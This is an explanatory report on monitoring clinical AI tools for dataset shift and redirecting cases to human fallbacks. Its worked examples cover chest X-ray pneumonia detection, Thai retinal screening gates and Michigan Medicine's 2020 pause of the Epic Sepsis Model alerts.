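# Redirecting Cases Away from AI Tools That Underperform or Face Unsuitable Inputs

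## What it means to redirect cases, and what has to be known first

Hospitals, government offices and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to process large numbers of similar cases. A case is one unit of work, such as a scan, a benefit application, a junction that a driverless car must cross, or a question to a chatbot. A tool that does well on average can still fail on some cases, in some places, or after conditions change. Redirection means moving the affected cases from the tool to a fallback, which may be a person, another system or an earlier version of the same tool.

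Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A hospital might use one such tool, trained on adults, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. One day a patient moves during the exposure, blurring the image. Some months later the hospital opens a children's ward, and the tool starts to receive X-rays of small children. Then the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and the contrast of every image changes slightly. The tool may well keep producing answers, and no individual answer need show that it has become less reliable.

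### Three levels of redirection

For the blurred image, only one case has to be moved. A radiographer repeats the exposure, or a radiologist reads the image unaided, and the tool stays in use for everyone else. This case-by-case redirection is called deferral. For the children, the hospital narrows the tool's permitted use. It changes its router, the software that decides which model, server or person handles a case, so that every child's X-ray goes to a radiologist. The new machine affects every image, so if accuracy has fallen badly, the hospital has to switch the tool off until someone has adapted it. Each broader response lowers coverage, the share of cases the tool still handles, and loses any benefit the tool provided on the cases it handled well.

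*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes all three responses in its account of 17 imaging tools at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. One tool outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain on CT scans. When it crashed on a scan, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Staff reported the crashes one at a time, and each looked unique until the annual review for 2024 compared failed scans with successful ones and found that many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners. The tool was failing because of the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce, not because of the scanners themselves. The team therefore changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Excluding the new scanners altogether would have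 been a simpler rule, but it would also have excluded scans that the tool could process.

The clinic withdrew another tool completely. The tool's weekly run count had dropped to zero after a change in the surrounding software, and staff who investigated learned that a different model could already do the same job.

Repairs fall between these levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses to a decline in performance, depending on the risk. Retraining takes time, though, so the cases have to be handled another way in the meantime.

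### How the data can change

A blurred scan is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a single input unlike those developers used to build and test the tool. Software can often catch it by examining that one image. A new scanner is harder to detect this way because each of its images may look acceptable alone. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) separates isolated errors from sustained ones because finding a sustained change usually requires a stream of observations. Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to build and test a tool and the data it now receives. It is called drift when the difference develops over time, and it comes in three basic kinds.

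In covariate shift, the inputs change. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a brain-tumour tool developed on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of other ages. The clinics' scans differ from the development scans in image quality and in the size and appearance of the brains.

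In prevalence shift, the share of positive cases changes, but positive cases look the same as before. For example, pneumonia might appear on one in ten chest X-rays in winter and one in fifty in summer.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer, or label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled them bacterial pneumonia; afterwards, the right label for the same image could be COVID-19 pneumonia.

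The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that some methods correct well for a change of scanner but fail when prevalence has changed. An alarm that detects only that something has changed is therefore not enough for a hospital to know what to do. In practice, different kinds of change also occur together. In the brain-tumour example, a different age range alters both how common each type of tumour is and how the brains look.

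### Accuracy on 1,000 cases

Most such tools give each case a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision: above it the tool flags the case, below it the tool does not. Suppose the pneumonia tool reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia, with these results:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

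Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 90 of 180, or 50%.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed pneumonias. If the tool now flags 80 of the patients with pneumonia and 45 of the healthy patients, specificity rises to 95% and positive predictive value to 64%, but the tool misses ten more patients with pneumonia. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed pneumonia is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

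If pneumonia appears in only 20 of every 1,000 X-rays in summer, instead of 100, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, the tool flags 18 of the 20 patients with pneumonia and 98 of the 980 healthy patients. Its positive predictive value falls from 50% to about 16%. To a radiologist who checks the flagged scans, the tool seems to have broken, although its chances of flagging a sick patient and a healthy one are the same as in winter. The hospital may want a different threshold for the season, but it has no evidence yet for switching the tool off.

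The totals can just as easily hide a real failure. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 X-rays came from a portable machine, five of those showed pneumonia, and the tool missed four of the five. Overall sensitivity would still be 90%.

### Why monitoring is hard

Nobody can fill in the table without labels, and cases in daily use arrive without them, as Castro and colleagues stress. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list missing reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because labels come late, cost too much or never come. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is based on three workshops and 87 papers.

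The time it takes to learn a case's outcome depends on the task. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical tools in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The outcome was typically known within 24 to 72 hours for a tool that predicted transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a tool for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and 2 to 8 weeks for a tool that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

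Sometimes a tool's success removes the label needed to evaluate it. Feng and colleagues discuss a system that warns of an imminent drop in blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, and the pressure holds. The record then doesn't show whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. The more effective the tool is, the faster its performance will appear to deteriorate. Hiding the warnings for a random subset of patients would give an unbiased measure of performance, but it raises an obvious ethical problem.

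Labels are also lost when no human reads the scans. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a tool that signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist, which ends the usual audits of disagreement between readers. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. In the table, ten missed pneumonias lie among 820 unflagged scans, so a radiologist would need to read 82 of them, chosen at random, to find one on average.

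Monitors therefore watch substitutes, the simplest of which is an earlier outcome, such as survival at five days for a tool that predicts survival at 30 days. Inputs are available even sooner. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and delayed data fields were a warning sign that appeared before or alongside the decline in the tools' performance, and they tracked it more closely than changes in patient demographics did. These are correlations from one organisation, but missing fields are useful in practice because they are visible at the moment of prediction.

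An unusual input does not necessarily lead to an error, however. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on past chest X-rays from two National Health Service trusts in the UK. At one trust, the software reduced each of 898 images to a set of numbers, measured how far each lay from the average, and marked 78 as outliers. About 90% of the outliers had image-quality problems, such as poor positioning. But the researchers had set the cut-off to mark roughly the most unusual tenth of images, so the method would mark a similar share of any ordinary batch. They also did not measure whether the AI products made more mistakes on the outliers.

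Outputs are also easy to count but hard to interpret. In the pneumonia example, the number of flags falls from 180 to 116 between winter and summer, and a tool that had started to miss pneumonias could produce a similar fall.

Overrides, where a person rejects the tool's answer, bring in human judgement, but their rate is also ambiguous. A high rate may mean that the tool is inaccurate, or that it is accurate but the software presents its answers badly, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook. A falling rate can also have more than one explanation. At the other trust in the FAMOS study, readers accepted about 70% of the AI's findings at first, and more as the sessions went on. Without labels, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good tool or had stopped checking it.

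The remaining source of information is complaints. At the Mayo Clinic, before systematic monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the technical team that results were missing, and by then their own reports were already late. Formal incident reports about medical devices are too rare to rely on alone.

For any monitored signal, someone has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. The standard method is a control chart, which plots a statistic over time between limits that mark its normal range. One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up successive deviations so that a small but persistent change eventually crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues simulated one for the blood-pressure tool, with one new patient at each step and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They introduced a change at step 30, and the chart crossed its limit at step 35. Tighter limits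 would have caught the change sooner but produced more false alarms. The five-step delay is also only possible if each outcome is known immediately. Where labels take two to eight weeks, that wait adds to the delay.

Running more charts makes a false alarm more likely. If a hospital ran 20 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. Luis and colleagues ran separate charts for every type of finding, for two AI products and for both directions of change, without correcting for the number of charts. They acknowledge that some of their signals may be due to chance.

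*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to cap the probability of a false alarm, shorten the average time to a correct one, and flag only shifts that push a tool's errors beyond a tolerated level. Detection can take longer when a shift follows a long stable period. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), a new detector kept false alarms below 5% and needed 2.2 to 3.8 more rounds of synthetic data to detect the change each time the stable period grew by a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, a period ten times as long would add only five to nine rounds.

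Hospitals are mostly far from this. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) described largely ad hoc checks, and one recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report wanted agreed thresholds for action and were often unsure what to do after an anomaly appeared. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes three tiers of alarm (investigate, recalibrate, roll back to the previous version) with numerical triggers, but adds that each institution must adjust the numbers to its own patients and tolerance for risk. The handbook advises writing down, before a tool goes live, the conditions for switching it off, which at least spares staff from having to invent them during a failure.

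### When redirection helps

Redirecting cases helps only if the fallback performs better than the tool on those cases and has capacity for them, so a correct alarm is not enough to justify it. Average performance is a poor guide to how the fallback will do on the redirected cases. A radiologist who is more accurate than the tool across all X-rays may do no better on a blurred one, in which case the useful fallback is to retake the X-ray. Even when the person is more accurate, the decision to defer should depend on whether avoiding the error is worth the person's time.

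Room for redirected cases matters most when a tool is switched off entirely, because all 1,000 X-rays then arrive at once, and cases stuck in a queue may fare worse than cases the tool handled imperfectly. The Mayo Clinic's artery scans met both conditions. The oversized scans often ran for more than 60 minutes before the tool crashed, and specialists then had to start drawing by hand anyway. Sending those scans straight to the specialists saved time, even though drawing by hand took 44 minutes, compared with 19 when the tool worked. The team had also checked with the people affected that the change would barely disturb their work.

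Each of the ten case studies below covers a different part of this chain. Three show what can prompt redirection: a poor image in Thai eye screening, a changed patient population for a sepsis tool in an American hospital, and a scanner update in Scottish breast screening. Work on chest X-rays and brain bleeds is about raising the alarm, both how to test a stream of cases for change and how other models can help when labels are missing. Research on deferral deals with which scans a tool should leave to clinicians, and San Francisco's robotaxis show what happens when too many vehicles need help at once. Chatbot services add redirection from one model to another. The cases from welfare, child protection and veterans' claims compare the caseworkers' record with the tool's, and the last study covers the laws that require someone to monitor a tool and suspend it.

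## Eye screening in Thailand: refusing images the tool cannot read

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can save a patient's sight, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes regularly. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried out an AI tool there to read these photographs, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Some photographs were blurred or dark. Google had planned for this by having software reject any image below a set quality, and the patient saw a specialist instead. This is a simple form of deferral, but the specialist worked at another clinic and could only see the patient on another day.

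### The clinics

Before the tool arrived, nurses took the photographs and sent them to an eye specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, report that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically received answers within one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking ones by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. The longest waits were ten weeks, according to the MIT Technology Review article. The tool could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes, and in the laboratory it had identified signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy.

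The researchers visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or a dark area may hide the part of the eye needed for a definite result. A clinician might still be able to read such an image, depending on their experience and the equipment they are used to.

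Nurses sometimes retook or edited a rejected photograph, but this took time they did not have. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

If no photograph passed, the patient had to travel, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't get another day off work. Nurses were most frustrated when they could see no disease in the rejected image. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral might require time and money.

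The team then changed the protocol so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image, together with the patient's medical records, before anyone told the patient to travel. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work, but gives no figures. The change affected only what happened after a rejection, so the software and its threshold could stay as they were.

### Later results with the same tool

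A larger Thai trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020 at nine primary care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) compared the tool with regional retina specialists on 7,651 patients. The tool found 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease and the specialists found 84.8%, with specificity of about 95% for both. But *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that the share of images the tool rejected ranged from 8% to 39%. Altogether, 31.5% of patients were referred for disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable image.

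In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) called some of the hoped-for benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance after an immediate referral and more consistent decisions about which images were unreadable. They also pointed out that a poor country's health system might have no specialist appointments for the extra patients.

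Better evidence on the rejections comes from India, where the tool had screened more than 600,000 people by 2025. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites and had three US ophthalmologists grade each one. The tool rejected 947 photographs (20.9%) as unreadable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). So at least 351 of the tool's rejections (37%) were photographs that the ophthalmologists could read, and more if the tool accepted any of the 596.

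The tool rejected 32.5% of the photographs of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding inside the eye and pupils that do not open fully may be the cause, though they lacked the images needed to confirm it. Better clinic lighting would not remove clouding caused by a cataract.

Part of the gap between the tool and the doctors was deliberate, because Google had set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle adjust it. A stricter threshold also makes the published accuracy look better, because the calculation leaves out the difficult images. The 97.0% sensitivity for severe disease in India covers only readable photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of screening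 studies, cites a count of nearly 31 studies in poorer countries that also left unreadable images out of their results.

### Gates that check stated conditions

An input gate is a check that runs before the tool and determines whether the tool should handle the case. The simplest kind checks the case against written conditions. A gate for the eye tool could require a sufficiently sharp and well-lit photograph of an adult's retina, taken with an approved camera. Software can read the camera and the patient's age from the file or the medical record. Checking sharpness and light requires a measurement or a second model trained on good and bad images, and either one needs a threshold. The Mayo Clinic's rule about image size and slice thickness was also this kind of gate.

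Such a gate can report which condition failed, which often helps staff decide what to do next. If the image is too dark, they can widen the pupil with eye drops. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested a hand-held camera on 700 patients. The share of patients with at least one eye that one or other of the doctors could not grade fell from 31.0% without drops to 11.4% with them. The Indian sites took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed, so a patient could still be screened after a photograph was rejected.

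A written list covers only the problems its writers foresaw. A sharp, well-lit photograph of an adult retina with a rare tumour would pass every condition above, even if the training data contained no tumours.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch the unforeseen cases by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because a small movement of the camera changes nearly every pixel. Many detectors therefore compare features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image just before it produces a diagnosis.

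The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Its square is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the list of features for the new image and μ is the average list for one class of training images, such as healthy retinas. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. In the version that *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out, all classes share one Σ, and the detector keeps the distance to the nearest class. Researchers usually set the cut-off so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) explains. One ordinary image in 20 therefore fails by design.

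Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose healthy retinas average (3, 3) on the two features and diseased retinas average (8, 8). Each feature has a variance of 1 within a class, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so an image that is high on one is usually high on the other. If a and b are the differences between an image's features and the class average, the formula becomes

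d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

Image A has features (5, 5). It differs from the healthy average by 2 on both, so d² = (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36, or about 4.4. Image B has features (5, 1), which differ from the healthy average by 2 and −2, so d² = (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40. A and B are the same straight-line distance from the healthy average, but in B one feature is high while the other is low, which almost never happens in the training data. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of the images in a class have a d² below 6, so a gate with that cut-off accepts A and rejects B.

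### Why the distance can mislead

Now suppose image B is a clear photograph from a new camera with unusual colours, and image C, with features (4, 4), shows the rare tumour. The last column below gives the tool's confidence that the retina is healthy, assuming both classes are equally common.

| Image | d² to healthy | d² to diseased | Gate | Confidence in "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary retina | 4.4 | 10.0 | Accept | 94% |
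| B: clear image, new camera | 40.0 | 67.8 | Reject | Over 99.99% |
| C: tumour absent from training | 1.1 | 17.8 | Accept | Over 99.9% |

The gate accepts the image of the tumour because the network was trained to separate diabetic damage from healthy tissue and learned only the features that do so. The tumour therefore hardly affects the two numbers, and the image is close to the healthy average. The gate rejects the clear photograph from the new camera, although a doctor could easily read it and the tool might well have read it correctly.

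The tool is least confident about the only ordinary image of the three, so confidence doesn't help to tell it apart from the other two. Confidence depends on how much nearer an image is to one class than to the other, and an image far from both can still be much nearer to one.

The bell-curve assumption also makes the detector less reliable because it doesn't allow for how strongly the overall size of the feature list varies between images. *Mahalanobis++* found this variation both within a class and from one class to another, and proposes scaling every feature list to the same overall size before computing the distance.

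How well detectors work depends heavily on what they have to tell apart. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) used abdominal CT scans as the familiar images and drew on a public collection that also includes X-rays, microscope slides and photographs of skin and retinas. Telling a retinal photograph from an abdominal scan is far easier than telling a usable retinal photograph from an unusable one, and a written condition about the body part would be a simpler way to do it. The study also built a second dataset to imitate the changes that clinics encounter.

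*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of detectors on medical images, reports how often a detector misclassifies one group of images, familiar or unfamiliar, when its cut-off is set to classify about 95% of the other group correctly. The error rates ranged from 10% to 97%. A detector near the top of that range is almost useless for deciding which images to refuse. A hospital would have to test a detector on the hospital's own difficult images before relying on it, and would still need to test whole batches of images, or compare several models, to catch subtler changes.

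### What a rejection costs

The harm from rejecting images depends on how many of the rejected patients are ill and how many of those are then examined another way. Brant and colleagues count a rejected image as a referral, and they report that all the patients in their sample with severe disease were referred. This is a fair measure of the software, but a patient who never attends the appointment still goes untreated.

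Attendance figures for patients with rejected images are hard to find. The closest Thai evidence comes from a community hospital that alternated weekly between AI and manual screening. In *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) report that 115 of the 129 patients whom the AI correctly flagged (89%) went to their referral. In the manual weeks, staff gave 164 patients a later appointment with a visiting ophthalmologist, who examined only 116 of them. The 29% who were not examined give a rough idea of how many patients miss a return visit when they have no finding yet.

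Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and the gate ends up rejecting 20.9% of them, the Indian rate for single photographs. Suppose also that 10.1% of the rejected patients have sight-threatening disease, the rate among the Indian photographs that doctors could read. The true rate may be higher, since the rejected patients are older and advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding that clouds the eye.

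The gate then sends away 209 patients, of whom about 21 have the disease. If 29% do not attend, 61 patients never see the specialist, and about six of them are at risk of losing their sight. Attendance can be much lower. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a Rwandan trial in which only 51.5% of patients attended a referral, even when they received an AI-supported result immediately. At that rate, about ten of the 21 patients with the disease would not see the specialist.

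Without a gate, the tool would read all 209 images and miss some disease, but patients with a positive result seem more likely to see the specialist than patients whose images are rejected. If 89% of flagged patients attend, against 71% of rejected ones, the tool would need to detect about 80% of the disease in the poor images to get as many sick patients to the specialist as the gate does. If it detects more, the gate does harm, unless the tool also raises a great many false alarms. Whether the tool detects that much is unknown, because the published accuracy figures leave out the rejected images.

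The revised Thai protocol avoids much of this problem. At the Indian rates, doctors could read at least 78 of the 209 rejected images. If about eight of those showed disease, the other 70 patients could stay at home, and at most 139 would need to travel. But specialists would have to read 209 extra images, and Thailand has few specialists.

### Sending the image instead of the patient

England's screening programme already has human graders who could check the images a tool cannot read. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial tools on 201,438 past screening visits in north-east London. They counted an unreadable image or a technical failure as a positive result, which in practice would send the image to a human grader. The patient would travel to a hospital only if the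 programme's graders confirmed the need. The clinics also widen every patient's pupils before taking the photographs.

The amount of work that reached those graders would depend on the tool. The eight tools marked between 23% and 74% of visits as positive, according to Retinal Physician. Across the 2.2 million people whom England screens each year, the tool that marked the fewest visits as positive would remove about 1.7 million visits from the graders' queue, and the tool that marked the most would remove 572,000.

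Few national programmes work this way yet. Retinal Physician lists three systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and reports national use in Singapore and Scotland, but no widespread adoption elsewhere. In Thailand, Google and the company Perceptra have announced AI screening for a million underserved people, many of whom would probably struggle to make a second trip.

Human graders also find some of these eyes difficult. In London screening records studied by Rudnicka and colleagues, first-line graders correctly referred 99% of patients under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but 92% of those aged 75 and over. If age has the same effect on the English tools as it had in India, a large share of the rejected images passed to graders will come from the older group.

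## The Epic sepsis model in 2020: a hospital switches a tool off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital, Michigan Medicine, stopped all alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool meant to warn staff before a patient develops sepsis. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and more than half of US hospitals and health systems use the company's record-keeping software. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves patients' chances of survival.

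Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model combines items from a patient's electronic record into a score between 0 and 100. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024).

### The decision in April 2020

The first warning came from nurses, who were reporting too many sepsis alerts three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, quotes Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the hospital, who said the nurses had found the number of alerts untenable.

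Singh chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, which decided to switch the alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame dataset shift in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-wrote. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial infection, so it changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. On this account, the hospital faced a concept shift.

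The letter doesn't mention a replacement for the alerts. Presumably nurses and doctors went back to relying on their own observation, and they were already finding most cases that way. Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of the hospital's sepsis cases from 2018 to 2020, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, though alerts may have prompted some of those orders.

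The committee had few milder options. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the model had fixed coefficients. The hospital therefore could not simply retrain it on the new patients. It could have raised the threshold, but the model would then have missed more sepsis.

### Alert volume at 24 hospitals

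In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alert counts supported the nurses' account. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to late April 2020, and aligned each hospital's data to the week of its first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

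| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert, which a hospital can calculate the same day, had stayed at 9% or 10% for the previous eight weeks, so the jump was easy to see. The jump was clearest in the larger hospitals and varied among the smaller ones.

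The count does not show that the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, without any change in the tool or in the patients who stayed.

The other 410 alerts a day must have had another cause, most likely that the new patients were sicker. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert about such a patient could well be correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

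Later evidence also casts some doubt on the letter's explanation. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of nine hospitals in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. The model may have still ranked patients much as before but given the new ones higher scores, so that more of them crossed the alert threshold. Even if so, the committee had a good reason to act, because nurses had limited time to answer alerts, whether or not the alerts were correct.

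### Accuracy before the pandemic

The model was already performing poorly before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

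The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan validation found 0.63. The weakness extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

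Epic disputed the Michigan result. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but the model already missed 67% of cases at that threshold, and a higher one could only have made it miss more. Epic also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study compared periods before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care may have contributed.

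The validation also suggests that switching the alerts off may have delayed treatment for some patients, but probably not many. Only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of those with the condition) both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, so one patient might have benefited for every 38 the model flagged.

The validation appeared in June 2021, 14 months after the pause. Monitoring only for changes in alert volume would not have revealed the problem sooner, because a tool that has always missed two-thirds of cases can produce a steady number of alerts.

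### How case mix changes the value of an alert

The formula behind the seasonal fall in positive predictive value in the pneumonia example also applies to sepsis alerts. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The top line is the share of all patients who receive a correct alert, and the second term below it is the share who receive a false one. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the model's sensitivity at Michigan as 33% and its specificity as 83%. With those values held fixed, 1,000 patients would produce these alerts:

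| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (3.5%) | 12 | 164 | 176 | 6.6% |
| 70 (7%) | 23 | 158 | 181 | 12.7% |
| 140 (14%) | 46 | 146 | 192 | 24.0% |

If sepsis becomes half as common, the total number of alerts falls by only 3%, so nurses would answer almost as many alerts but find about half as many sick patients. For a tool this weak, alert volume is therefore a poor way to detect a change in prevalence. More sepsis alone could hardly have caused the 2020 surge in alerts, since even a doubling of sepsis would add only 6%.

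The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, and often they don't. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). With the younger group's sensitivity and specificity, the calculation gives a positive predictive value of about 77% for the older group. The actual figure was 13.7%, lower than the younger group's 22.9%, because many older patients without sepsis had high scores, which reduced specificity from 99.2% to 67.8%.

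Hospitals with sicker patients appear to have had the same difficulty with the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very ill patients. A hospital that fills with such patients, as many did in spring 2020, could therefore see many more false alerts even if the model worked exactly as before for each type of patient.

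### How treatment changes the labels

If a hospital tries to settle the matter by checking alerts against outcomes, it has the same problem as with the blood-pressure warning, because a successful response to an alert removes the evidence that the alert was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such responses confounding medical interventions.

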